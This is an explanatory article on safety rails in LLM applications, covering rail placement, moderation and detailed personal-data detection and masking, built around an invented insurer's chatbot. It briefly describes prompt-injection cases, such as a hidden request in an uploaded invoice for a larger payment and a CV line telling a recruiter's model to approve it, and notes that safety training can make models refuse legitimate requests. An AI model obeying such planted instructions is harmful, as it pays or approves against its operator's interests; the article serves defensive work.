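# Safety rails in the request path of LLM applications: output validation, personal-data detection, toxicity filtering and jailbreak detection

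## What a safety rail is and where it sits in a request

A safety rail is a check that runs on live traffic between a user, a large language model (LLM) and whatever acts on the model's answer. It checks text at one point in that path and then lets it through, blocks it, changes it or flags it for human review. Companies build LLMs into customer support, search, coding tools and office software, and nobody can list in advance everything that users will type or the model will write, so rails check the text during use. Vendors also sell them as guardrails, safeguards or filters. A rail can be a few lines of pattern matching, such as a rule that recognises card numbers, or it can itself be a language model.

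The request path is the series of steps a live request goes through, from the user's message to the delivered answer or action. A rail's position on that path largely determines what it can catch.

### One request to an insurer's assistant

Dana Whitfield, an invented customer, opens her home insurer's support chat. She writes that a pipe burst in her kitchen on Sunday, gives her policy number and asks whether she is covered. She also uploads the plumber's invoice for £640 and asks the insurer to pay it.

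The application finds the clause on water damage in the insurer's documents. It then sends the model a prompt, one long text containing the insurer's standing instructions to the model, the clause, the invoice, the conversation so far and Whitfield's message. To look something up or pay somebody, the model must write a tool call, a short structured text that names one of the insurer's functions and supplies values for it, such as a policy number or an amount. Ordinary code runs the function and adds the result to the prompt. After a policy lookup and a payment request, the model writes its answer and the application shows it to Whitfield. Copies of most of this end up in the logs.

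A rail can sit at almost every step of that path. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for the open-source library NeMo Guardrails, sorts rails by position into input, retrieval, dialog, execution and output rails, and describes input and output rails as the most common. The map below adds the logs, where a check runs too late to stop the request but can still detect problems.

| Point in the request | What is available only there | A check the insurer might run |
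|---|---|---|
| User's message (input rail) | The customer's own words, before any model receives them | Replace the name and policy number with placeholders |
| Retrieved documents (retrieval rail) | Each document separately, with its source known | Look for instructions hidden in the invoice |
| Conversation (dialog rail) | The order of the turns and the step that should come next | Steer a request for investment advice back to insurance |
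| Tool call and its result (execution rail) | The exact action before it happens, then the raw data that comes back | Compare the payment with the invoice and the policy limit |
| Answer (output rail) | The words that the customer is about to read | Look for promises that the policy does not support |
| Logs | Many requests side by side | Find an account whose tool calls keep failing |

The invoice needs its own check because its origin is lost when the application assembles the prompt. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that an LLM doesn't inherently separate instructions from data. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far. Before assembly, the application knows which sentences came from the insurer and which from a plumber, but the model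 receives them as a single text.

Unlike the other rails, dialog rails concern the course of a conversation more than any single message. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes a design in which an LLM first reduces the user's message to a short standard phrase. If the phrase matches one that the developer has defined, the developer's script determines the next step. Otherwise, the LLM generates the next step itself. So a question about politics can get the same scripted deflection however the user words it, as long as the LLM reduces it to the right phrase.

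At the tool call, an error can cause a wrong action as well as bad text. A harm classifier would pass a payment of £6,400 in place of £640 because the text is inoffensive, but a check that compares the two amounts would catch it. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends rating every tool as low, medium or high risk, according to whether it only reads or also writes, whether its effects can be undone, what permissions it needs and how much money it can move. The application can then pause before using a high-risk tool for a further check or a human decision. In the insurer's case, the policy lookup runs at once and the payment waits for that check or decision.

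Only an output rail can check what the model wrote. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that recommends stealing one from a zoo. The question is harmless, so an input rail would rightly pass it.

The insurer has to decide how much to log, and the advice conflicts. David C advises recording enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially the model's full input and output along with its tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones can give early warning. In the documentation for *Guardrails*, a library that wraps checks around calls to a model, OpenAI tells developers to avoid storing blocked content and makes them responsible for any personal data they retain. Both recommendations are sensible, but a log complete enough to reconstruct an attack also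 holds Whitfield's name, address and claim. If the insurer masks her details for the model but writes the raw message to a log file, the privacy risk moves to the log.

### What a rail can do with the text

A rail has five possible actions. It can pass the text unchanged, as it should for Whitfield's question about cover and nearly all other traffic.

A rail can block a request or a response. If another customer asks the assistant to write a false plumber's invoice, the application returns a fixed message instead. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes blocking both the input and the response. If a check on the input intervenes, the user gets a preset message and the service discards any model output. If a check on the response intervenes, the preset message replaces the answer.

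A safety rail can mask text by replacing only the sensitive value. For example, it can change "Dana Whitfield" to [PERSON_1] and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged, so the assistant can still answer the question. According to the AWS news blog, Amazon's service can either reject the whole request when it contains personal data or replace the data with tags such as [NAME-1].

A rail can rewrite text. If the model's answer to Whitfield includes a promise that the insurer will pay for everything, the rail can replace it with a sentence saying that a claims handler will confirm the amount. Rewriting also includes repairing a broken data structure before another program reads it.

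A rail can also flag the text, which means leaving it unchanged and recording a warning. For example, a customer who sounds desperate about money after a flood should get an answer, but a member of staff should perhaps see the conversation too. A cautious team can also use flagging to test a new rail. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode" in which the filters evaluate traffic but take no action, so the team can count mistakes before they affect customers.

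Flagging an answer is separate from deciding to block it. OpenAI warns in its moderation guide that a refusal can be flagged because it mentions the harmful thing it refuses to help with. The guide therefore tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. An application that blocked every flagged answer would sometimes block a refusal that its developers wanted.

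### Rails and the model's own safety training

The insurer's model refuses some requests even without a separate rail because the model's developer trained it to, typically by having people rate answers and adjusting the model towards the ones they preferred. Rebedea and colleagues call the result "embedded" rails, in contrast to the "programmable" rails that an application's developer writes and runs outside the model.

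Training has the wider reach because it affects every answer, including answers to requests that nobody foresaw, but the insurer cannot edit it. A model does not learn from general training that this insurer's assistant must not approve claims above a certain sum, or that Whitfield may see her own policy but not her neighbour's. The insurer should write such rules into the prompt, though Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, point out that instructions in a prompt do not guarantee the model's behaviour. They add that training gives only statistical assurances, because it samples an effectively unlimited range of conversations very thinly, and that reducing risk through training often makes the model refuse legitimate requests.

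A developer can inspect safety rails, change them in an afternoon and keep them when switching to another model. But rails catch only what someone thought to define. Ramnauth and colleagues note that moderation classifiers depend on fixed categories and finite labelled data, so they can miss subtle harm and harm in other languages. They add that most application frameworks check individual inputs and outputs, while some harm builds up over many turns that are each acceptable alone.

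This is the case for running both, and there is some evidence that their effects add up. Rebedea and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo on equal numbers of harmful and helpful prompts. Without rails, 93% of the harmful prompts were blocked. With an input rail and an output rail, each a prompted LLM, the figure rose to nearly 99%, but 2% of the helpful prompts were blocked too. The result is from 2023 and is little guide to how the rails would perform against a determined attacker, because the prompts came from existing collections and were not written to get past these rails. It does fit the toolkit's own advice to avoid using programmable rails as a stand-alone solution wherever possible.

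### Who causes the harm and who suffers it

People often use "unsafe" for several problems that have little in common except that a rail might help with them. We can separate these problems fairly well by asking who causes each one and who it harms.

| Problem | Who or what causes it | Who suffers | In the insurer's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | The user or the model | The reader, or the people whom the text targets | An insulting reply to a distressed customer |
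| Data leakage | Often a mistake with no attacker | The person whose data it is, or the data's owner | Whitfield's address turns up in another customer's chat |
| Jailbreak | The user | Mostly third parties, and the operator | A customer talks the assistant into explaining how to stage a fire |
| Prompt injection | Usually the author of text that the model processes | The user or the operator | An uploaded invoice carries a hidden request for a larger payment |
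| Malformed output | A model error | The program that reads the output, then the customer | The amount field contains a sentence where a number should be |

Unlike the attacks, leakage doesn't require an attacker. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* gives the example of a model that sends an external tool more data than the user expected. An insurer that checked only for hostile messages would miss this.

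People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user wants help that the model should refuse. In a typical prompt injection, the user is innocent and the instructions come from someone else, who may have no access to the system. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. Willison (2024), the software developer who named prompt injection, objected to using the terms interchangeably. He defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters inside a model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins trusted and untrusted text into one prompt, as quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*.

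The terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" are not used consistently. Rebedea and colleagues treat them as synonyms, while *LLM guardrails*, a guide by Sobolik and George from the monitoring company Datadog, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Anyone comparing products therefore has to check which text a "prompt attack" filter inspects, because one that inspects only Whitfield's message won't detect an attack in the invoice.

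The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, published a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for LLM applications in August 2026. The list ranks prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency third. Excessive agency means an application gives its model more functions, permissions or independence than the task requires, so a bad output can do real damage. The list also includes improper output handling, which would cover the insurer's malformed amount, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

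The order reflects practitioners' judgement rather than incident counts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not make the top ten if risks were ranked by incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to prevent it, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if the threat were overrated. For leaked information, the practitioners' ranking closely matches the incident record.

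### Counting hits and false alarms

Any rail can miss something it should catch or stop something harmless. Suppose the insurer's staff read 1,000 messages, find 50 that the input rail should catch, and then run the rail on all 1,000.

| | Rail flags it | Rail passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should be caught | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of the things a rail should catch that it does catch (40 out of 50, or 80%). Precision is the share of its alarms that are right (40 out of 59, or about 68%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that it wrongly flags (19 out of 950, or 2%). Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to mix up. Almost a third of this rail's alarms are wrong, even though it flags only 2% of harmless traffic.

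Many rails return a score and act when it exceeds a threshold. If the insurer raises the threshold, the rail might flag only 30 of the 50 bad messages and 4 of the harmless ones. Precision would then rise to 88% and the false-positive rate would drop to 0.4%, but recall would fall to 60%. Because recall changes with the threshold, a vendor's recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

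Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide here because a rail that never flagged anything would be right on 950 of the 1,000 messages. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the same effect in an audit of human labellers at OpenAI, whose agreement could look very high simply because almost everything was harmless. Harmful content can be far rarer in real traffic than in the insurer's sample. The team found self-harm in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts, and the rarer the target, the larger the share of alarms that are false.

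### From comment moderation to the rails of 2026

The first tools came from social media, where platforms such as YouTube and Reddit built large moderation systems and Google's Jigsaw unit offered Perspective API for scoring toxic comments. OpenAI brought the idea to LLM applications on 10 August 2022. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) announced a free endpoint that checked text for sexual, hateful and violent content and for the promotion of self-harm. At first the endpoint covered only content generated through OpenAI's interface. NVIDIA followed in April 2023 with NeMo Guardrails, which let developers program their own rails, and Meta released Llama Guard that December. Inan and colleagues had found the older moderation services a poor fit for LLMs because those services did not distinguish the user's text from the assistant's, enforced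 one fixed policy, did not let customers retrain them and ran on small models. Llama Guard is an LLM with seven billion parameters that reads the policy as part of its prompt, so a developer can change the categories without retraining it.

As of 2026, the large providers offer rails as settings. OpenAI returns moderation scores for the input and output in the same call that generates the answer. These scores cover the values in tool calls and the tool results, but not tool names or descriptions. AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists filters with adjustable strength for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks, as well as options to remove or mask sensitive information. Google Cloud lets developers combine blocklists, safety levels and a custom prompt to screen queries. The service in Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* can check a retrieved document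 or a tool's data without generating an answer, so the same rails can be used at several points in the request path.

Safety rail products use only a few kinds of mechanism. Fixed rules match words, patterns and lengths. Trained classifiers score text for harm or attack, and recognisers detect personal data. Guard models check text against a written policy. Schema checks test whether a structured output has the fields and types that the next program requires. The insurer will probably want some of each, since a pattern that reliably finds a card number does not help recognise a threat.

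## Finding personal data in prompts and responses

Suppose Dana Whitfield, the insurer's customer, sends a second message: "hi its dana whitfield again, policy HN-204418. please pay the plumber, Tomasz Reid, his number is 07700 900412. im asthmatic and the damp makes it worse". The message contains at least five pieces of personal data (PII), which is information that identifies a person or could be linked to one. The insurer already has her name and issued the policy number. The plumber's name and phone number belong to a man who may never have dealt with the insurer. Her asthma is health information, which has no fixed format and which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive.

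A detector scans a message and returns spans. A span is a stretch of text with a start, an end, a type and usually a score, such as "Tomasz Reid", person, 0.85. The rail then acts on each span, most often by replacing it with a placeholder. Developers can choose from four families of detector, and many production systems combine at least two.

### Patterns and checksums

A regular expression (regex) is a formal description of a text pattern. One for US Social Security numbers matches three digits, two digits and four digits, joined by hyphens. The insurer could quickly write one for its own policy numbers. A regex can also check the text next to the value. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses one for US postcodes that requires a state code before the number, as in "TN 38103", but masks only the digits. Its regex for dates of birth requires "DOB" or "Date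 of birth" before the date, so employment years stay in the text.

Shape is weak evidence for a long number, though. Sixteen digits could be a payment card, an order reference or a parcel. Card numbers have a built-in test because the issuer calculates the last digit from the others. Take 5555 5555 5555 4444, which payment companies publish for testing, and run the Luhn check on it:

1. Start from the right. Leave the first digit alone, double the second, leave the third, double the fourth and so on.
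2. Where doubling gives a two-digit result, subtract 9. A doubled 4 becomes 8. A doubled 5 becomes 10, and then 1.
3. Add everything up. The doubled digits give two 8s and six 1s, which makes 22. The untouched digits are two 4s and six 5s, which makes 38. The total is 60.
4. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10, as 60 is.

Changing any single digit of a valid number makes it fail the check. A random string of digits still passes one time in ten, so the check removes about 90% of the false alarms that unrelated numbers of the right length would cause. International bank account numbers (IBANs) have a stricter test, based on the remainder after division by 97.

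Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, argue against making the checksum a condition of detection. If Whitfield mistypes one digit of her card number, it fails the Luhn check but still reveals the other fifteen. Their detector flags anything that the text presents as a card number and leaves checksums to a later step, since the rules vary by country and change over time. The insurer could compromise by requiring a valid checksum for a bare number but not for one next to the word "card".

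Any pattern that matches "Tomasz Reid" also matches job titles and place names. The insurer can find "dana whitfield" without a model because she has logged in, so it can run an exact search, ignoring capitals, for the name on her account. Yashwant and colleagues call this a known-entity rule. It takes almost no compute, but it can't find the plumber, Tomasz Reid, because his name isn't on her account.

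### Named-entity recognition and Presidio

Named-entity recognition (NER) uses a statistical model to label spans of text that name people, places and organisations. The model uses the surrounding words, so it can recognise a name that never appeared in its training data. Microsoft Presidio, a widely used open-source toolkit, runs an NER model from the language-processing library spaCy alongside patterns and checksums. It also considers nearby words that help identify a match, and returns the spans that score above a threshold.

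The NER model can miss a name because of a missing capital letter or comma, and customers often leave these out. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 tutoring transcripts that a US company had already redacted with Presidio, and found 159 names still in them. In their made-up examples of the failure, Presidio finds the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia", and finds Alex in a greeting only when the greeting ends with a comma.

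Presidio also flagged far too much in those transcripts. After the team corrected the labels and reran the standard version, Presidio flagged 3,386 false dates in a set with three real ones, largely because fractions such as 4/12 look like dates. Its precision was 0.254 and its recall 0.747. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports a milder case of the same problem. Only 50.78% of the items Presidio flagged as dates of birth were correct, because its date recogniser flags every date. An insurer that masked every date would hide the day the pipe burst, which the model needs in order to answer.

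Teams can prevent many of these errors through configuration. Yashwant and colleagues cut every name off at a line break because spaCy sometimes ran a name into the address below it. They also added a list of words that can't be part of a name, after the model tagged the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person. They note that every project needs its own list.

### Classifiers trained for personal data

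GLiNER models take a text and a list of category names in plain words, such as "person name", "policy number" or "medical condition", and score how well each span of the text fits each name. Users can add a category by adding a phrase to the list, without retraining the model. But Hsu and Berlin point out that popular versions process the category names again with every message, so a longer list slows down all traffic. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) includes a variant that encodes the names once and stores the result. Its pipeline still uses fixed rules to detect emails, bank cards and access tokens.

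OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which the company released for free download in April 2026, instead has eight fixed categories, listed in its model card (OpenAI, 2026): private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and dates, plus account numbers and secrets such as passwords. "Private" is part of the definition, so the model should mask a customer's birthday but leave the date of an election. It should catch everything in Whitfield's message except the asthma, which fits none of the eight categories.

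Privacy Filter has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million of them at a time, so it can run on a laptop. It assigns every token to a class in a single pass rather than generating text. A span may cover several tokens, so each of the eight categories has four classes: the first token of a span, tokens in the middle, the last token, and a token that is a whole span by itself. A background class for everything else brings the total to 33.

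Choosing the likeliest class for each token separately can produce nonsense. Suppose the model gives these invented probabilities for the plumber's name, with one token per word:

| Token | Begins a name | Ends a name | Whole name | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasz | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Reid | 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

If each word is labelled separately, "Tomasz" is labelled as a whole name and "Reid" as the end of a name, which is impossible because no name has begun. Privacy Filter avoids this with "constrained" decoding, which scores whole sequences of labels and rules out the impossible ones. "Begins" followed by "ends" scores 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28. The next best permitted sequence, a whole name followed by background, scores 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10. The decoder therefore masks both words as one name.

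A long message has far too many sequences to try one by one. The Viterbi algorithm avoids this by moving through the text and keeping, at each token, only the best route into each class. With logarithms in place of probabilities, so that scores add up, it finds the sequence of classes y₁ to y_T with the highest total:

score = start(y₁) + Σ token(t, y_t) + Σ transition(y_{t−1}, y_t) + end(y_T)

An operator can adjust the transition term. Six settings control how readily the decoder stays in the background, opens a span, continues it, closes it or passes straight from one span to the next. To increase recall, the operator penalises long runs of background and favours opening and continuing spans. If a lone "Reid" scores 0.6 as background and 0.4 as a name, the decoder normally leaves it unmasked. A penalty that halves the weight of background lowers the 0.6 to 0.3, so the decoder masks the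 word. It also masks every harmless word with the same two scores, and spans tend to grow longer, so precision falls. Moving the settings the other way has the opposite effect.

These settings can't add a category. An insurer that wants to mask health conditions has to fine-tune the model by training it further on its own labelled examples.

### Prompted language models

A general-purpose LLM can do the same job from written instructions. Zhou and colleagues asked several models to find every piece of text that matched one of 17 categories and label it with its category. LLMs are unreliable at counting characters, so *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) has the model return only the matching words and uses ordinary code to find them in the original. If the model changes a letter when copying a word, the search fails, and in a live rail the personal data would stay in the text.

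LLMs are good at using context. On the tutoring transcripts, Gemini 3 Pro scored an F1 of 0.821 against Presidio's 0.379. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only when both are. Recall was nearly the same for the two systems, but Gemini's precision was 0.888 against Presidio's 0.254. Gemini's prompt marked which passages were mathematical, but its F1 was almost as high (0.818) with a plain prompt.

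Using an LLM to detect personal data adds delay and expense, and it can create a privacy problem of its own. The insurer has to finish masking before it calls the main model, and if an outside provider hosts the detector, the insurer has to send that provider the unmasked message. An LLM makes sense as a detector mainly where a company runs it on its own machines or already trusts the provider with the data.

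### What detection adds to the waiting time

Developers often use patterns alone because they expect a model to slow the application down. Yashwant and colleagues measured the delay with 100 synthetic résumés of about 520 characters each. The résumés contained 900 pieces of personal data to remove and 600 business terms, such as skills and employers, to keep. All four designs they tested used the known-entity rule for the applicant's name.

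| Design | How it finds other people's names | Median time | Personal data caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regex | It doesn't | 0.20 ms | 88.9% |
| Presidio | Full Presidio | 37.59 ms | 100% |
| Hybrid | Presidio for names, regex for the rest | 30.23 ms | 100% |
| Fast hybrid | spaCy's NER component alone, regex for the rest | 13.48 ms | 100% |

The regex design missed 100 values, all of them names of references listed at the end of résumés. Like Whitfield's plumber, these people appear in the text but not in the system's records.

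The perfect scores deserve little weight. The program that wrote the résumés drew the references from a pool of five names and put them in the same place each time, so the rise from 88.9% to 100% depended on whether spaCy could recognise those five names. All four designs kept every business term, but the model-based ones did so only with the list that included "jack". Yashwant and colleagues expect all the designs to miss some personal data in messy real text.

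The timings are more useful. Once the detector is running, it adds too little delay to be a good reason to leave names in the text. The median model call in a typical workload took 9,120 ms, so Presidio added 0.41% to the wait and the fast hybrid 0.15%. Presidio would add less than 4% even if the model answered in one second. The team estimates that the fast hybrid would take about 135 ms on a document ten times as long. Presidio took five seconds to start, which matters if a service starts a new process to handle a request.

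### REDACT and RedactionBench

Vats and colleagues built a much harder test, REDACT, which has 13,427 synthetic records in 25 languages. The records include chats, emails, tickets and log entries, and cover 51 types of personal data. The researchers labelled some of these types as highly sensitive: religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, political party, union membership, crime, illness, allergies and date of birth. They ran five detectors on 1,000 of the records, 40 in each language.

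| Detector | F1, any overlap counts | F1, exact boundaries | Recall on highly sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.42 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.77 |

Presidio missed 93% of the data that could do a person the most harm. It also found only 2% of partial values, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. Teams can add recognisers to Presidio, as Yashwant and colleagues did for street addresses, so it can do better than these results. But no set of patterns can cover every way of mentioning an illness, such as "im asthmatic".

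Two of the higher figures probably overstate performance. Much of Privacy Filter's 0.57 came from its broad labels for accounts and identity numbers, and it still detected religion poorly. The LLMs' recall may be partly due to the generated text, which tends to state a faith or a diagnosis explicitly. However, newer LLMs have come out since, so the gap between LLMs and Presidio has probably not closed.

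In *REDACTIONBENCH*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) object to defining personal data by a fixed list of types. They start from contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the norms of the setting it came from. Those norms cover who holds the information, whom it concerns, who receives it and why. A phone number that is harmless in a public directory may not be harmless in a medical record.

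The benchmark has 200 documents, about half of them based on real ones, and labels each sensitive item as mandatory or contextual. Mandatory items, such as API keys (strings that give a program access to a service), need masking everywhere. Contextual items can be either masked or left visible. The R-Score is the number of mandatory items a detector covers, divided by the total number of mandatory items plus penalties for sloppy or needless masking. For example, a detector that covers eight of ten mandatory items and wrongly masks a few words in two harmless passages scores 8 ÷ (10 + 2), or 0.67. Cleanly masking a contextual item normally doesn't affect the score.

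Claude Opus 4.6, using a file-editing tool, scored highest at 0.71. Privacy Filter scored 0.58 and the best GLiNER model 0.47. The team also asked 85 people to redact part of the collection. They agreed with the labels on 89.4% of the mandatory items and 94.1% of the harmless text, but masked only 47.7% of the contextual items. Some people masked every contextual item and others hardly any. More training data won't settle that disagreement, so the insurer has to decide in its written policy whether to mask the name of a customer's street.

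The theory matters most for the model's answers. Whitfield's address is appropriate in her own chat but a leak in her neighbour's, and a detector returns the same span in both. For an output rail, the application must therefore also compare each span with the logged-in customer's account. This reverses the known-entity rule, since the rail lets the customer's own details through and blocks anyone else's.

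### Why the same detector scores 0.96 and 0.46

Privacy Filter's scores range from excellent to poor depending on the dataset. OpenAI reports an F1 of 0.960 on PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic benchmark from the dataset maker AI4Privacy. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the model on 32 benchmarks and got 0.855 on AI4Privacy data but 0.464 on SPY, a set of synthetic medical questions. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports 0.587 on the 100-item sample that comes with the model, where dates caused 44.5% of the false positives.

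Part of the spread comes from what each benchmark counts as personal data. SPY labels only details of the person who wrote the question. If a patient mentions her doctor, masking the doctor's name counts as a false alarm, even though a real application might want it masked. OpenAI also ran Privacy Filter on SPY, which also includes legal questions, and measured a precision of 0.414 and a recall of 0.795. Fine-tuning the model on a tenth of SPY's training data raised its F1 from 0.545 to 0.962. Evidently the model could already find the data and mainly needed to learn the benchmark's conventions, which include some odd account numbers. *GLiNER Guard* reports only recall on SPY, on the grounds that precision there isn't a fair comparison.

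The labels may also be unreliable. Hsu and Berlin used GPT-5 Mini to relabel an AI4Privacy dataset according to one written definition for each category. In five categories, including card and passport numbers, 59–86% of the labelled items lost their label. One of them was the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which the original dataset calls a passport number although nothing in the sentence indicates that it is one. Two other LLMs agreed with the new labels in only 68% and 72% of a sample of these disputed cases, so the relabelling has errors too. Still, a detector trained on such data could learn that any code in that format is a passport number, score well on the dataset's own test and then wrongly flag order numbers in use.

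OpenAI found mistakes in PII-Masking-300k as well and published a corrected F1 of 0.974. The correction removed about 10,000 of Privacy Filter's false alarms because another model classified them as real personal data that was unlabelled in the dataset. People checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with all of them. OpenAI tried the same review on the items that Privacy Filter had missed, but people agreed with the reviewing model only 85% of the time, so OpenAI did not correct for those, which meant the correction could only raise the score. OpenAI had also excluded dataset categories that match none of Privacy Filter's eight categories, whereas REDACT averages over types that Privacy Filter was never built to find.

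The scores also depend on how matches are counted. The 0.960 is calculated per token, and it drops to 0.926 if a span has to match as a whole. On REDACT, Privacy Filter's score falls from 0.512 to 0.171 when the boundaries must be exact, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's drops very little. Neither rule distinguishes between masking an extra comma, which is harmless, and leaving a surname unmasked, which is not.

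Personal data in chat can also be harder to detect than in a benchmark of full sentences, because a message may give no clue to what the data is. OpenAI wrote test sentences in which a clue to the category came before the value, after it, or not at all. Overall recall was 0.863 with the clue before the value, 0.705 with it after and 0.584 without one. For phone numbers, recall fell from 0.919 to 0.574 and then 0.318. If a customer answers "What's your number?" with only digits, the clue is in the question, and a rail that checks each message alone misses it. Passing the previous question to the detector along with the answer is an easy improvement.

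For languages other than English, the published results conflict. Uppala measured F1 scores of 0.027 in Ukrainian and 0.038 in Farsi and advises against using the model for non-Latin scripts. OpenAI reports 0.895 in Russian and 0.878 in Arabic. Uppala tested the model on names from general text, where it scored only 0.397 even in English, perhaps because it is meant to ignore public figures. OpenAI tested it on sentences generated by its own GPT models. Neither test used text much like a Ukrainian customer's complaint, so a company with Ukrainian customers should label a few hundred real messages and test the model on them before relying on either result.

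### Choosing a detector for each kind of data

No single detector is best for everything in Whitfield's message, and the insurer doesn't have to choose only one.

| Data | Where to start | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Card numbers, IBANs, emails, the company's own reference numbers | Patterns, with a checksum where one exists | Mistyped or spelled-out values |
| The logged-in customer's name and details | Exact search from the account record | Nicknames and misspellings |
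| Other people's names and addresses | Privacy Filter or an NER model | Lower-case and uncommon names |
| Phone numbers and dates | Patterns plus a classifier that also gets the previous turn | Harmless numbers and dates |
| Health, religion, union membership | An LLM under the company's control, or a fine-tuned classifier | Vague mentions |
| Passwords, API keys and other secrets | Patterns for known key formats plus Privacy Filter | New formats, hashes and sample keys |

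Patterns belong in the first row because they take the least compute and are the easiest to check. They are less accurate when formats vary more. The rules in *GLiNER Guard* scored 100 on emails and 95.5 on bank cards, but only 60.4 on phone numbers. An ordinary pattern also misses any number that a user writes out in words. Privacy Filter's recall on values with spelled-out digits was 0.674.

Names and addresses are hard for every method. Averaged over five datasets, Uppala's F1 scores for Privacy Filter were 0.78 for emails and 0.76 for phone numbers, but 0.49 for addresses and 0.40 for names. A company with some labelled data can often do better with a smaller model. On AI4Privacy data, XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model, outperformed Privacy Filter after fine-tuning on about 500 examples. It needed only 100 examples for customer support in French, German or Spanish, and about 1,000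 for medical questions. Uppala's matching rule was more lenient towards XLM-RoBERTa, so the model may need more examples than these results suggest. With only 100 examples, training on a single label for all personal data gave a higher F1 score (0.634) than training on 17 separate labels (0.360).

Good labels can matter more than model size. Hsu and Berlin trained a model with 141 million parameters on 1.12 million relabelled examples and compared it with GLiNER models and Privacy Filter. They first set every detector to raise few alarms on 100,000 real chatbot conversations. The small model had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons when scored against their own labels, and in 9 of 14 when scored against the original labels.

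The evidence favors an LLM for detecting the asthma, and the high recall on REDACT's sensitive data justifies the cost if such disclosures are common. The insurer should first decide whether to mask them at all. A claims assistant may need to know that a customer with asthma is living in a damp house, and masking would then make the answer worse without keeping the information from anyone who shouldn't have it. If the insurer is concerned about the log, it can mask only the logged copy.

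Unlike other personal data, many secrets have a recognisable prefix or look random, and they turn up mostly in code, configuration files and logs. Presidio is a weak choice for detecting them. None of the 32 API keys in *SurrogateShield*'s test messages fell within the types that Presidio looks for. Privacy Filter found 96.5% of the secret tokens in a collection of source code, with a precision of 0.747. OpenAI warns that the filter can miss new credential formats and keys split up by the surrounding code, and that it may mask harmless hashes and sample passwords. The filter's recall also fell from 0.708 to 0.361 when no word such as "password" introduced the secret.

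A coding assistant therefore needs its own test. On RedactionBench's code files, Privacy Filter scored 0.62, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.58, but on logs it scored 0.23 to Claude's 0.44. Patterns for the key formats a company uses will catch many of the misses, and the company can also search for its own live credentials directly, since it has the list. When a rail finds a working key in a prompt or a log, the owner should revoke the key and issue a new one rather than rely on masking, because somebody may already have copied it.

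## Replacing personal data and restoring it afterwards

Once a detector finds a span of personal data, the application can block the whole request, delete the span, or replace it with a generic mask, a numbered placeholder unique to that value, or a realistic false value. Suppose Dana Whitfield sends a third message: "dana whitfield here, HN-204418. tomasz reid fixed the pipe, ana costa dried the floor. pay tomasz reid £640 and ask ana costa for an invoice".

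| Method | What the model receives | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Nothing | Nothing, until Whitfield rewrites the message |
| Delete | "here, . fixed the pipe, dried the floor. pay £640 and ask for an invoice" | Recognise a repair claim, though it may conclude that Whitfield did the work herself |
| Generic mask | "[REDACTED] here, [REDACTED]. [REDACTED] fixed the pipe, [REDACTED] dried the floor. pay [REDACTED] £640 and ask [REDACTED] for an invoice" | See that somebody is owed £640, but not who |
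| Numbered placeholders | "[PERSON_1] here, [POLICY_1]. [PERSON_2] fixed the pipe, [PERSON_3] dried the floor. pay [PERSON_2] £640 and ask [PERSON_3] for an invoice" | Request the right payment and draft a reply for the application to complete |
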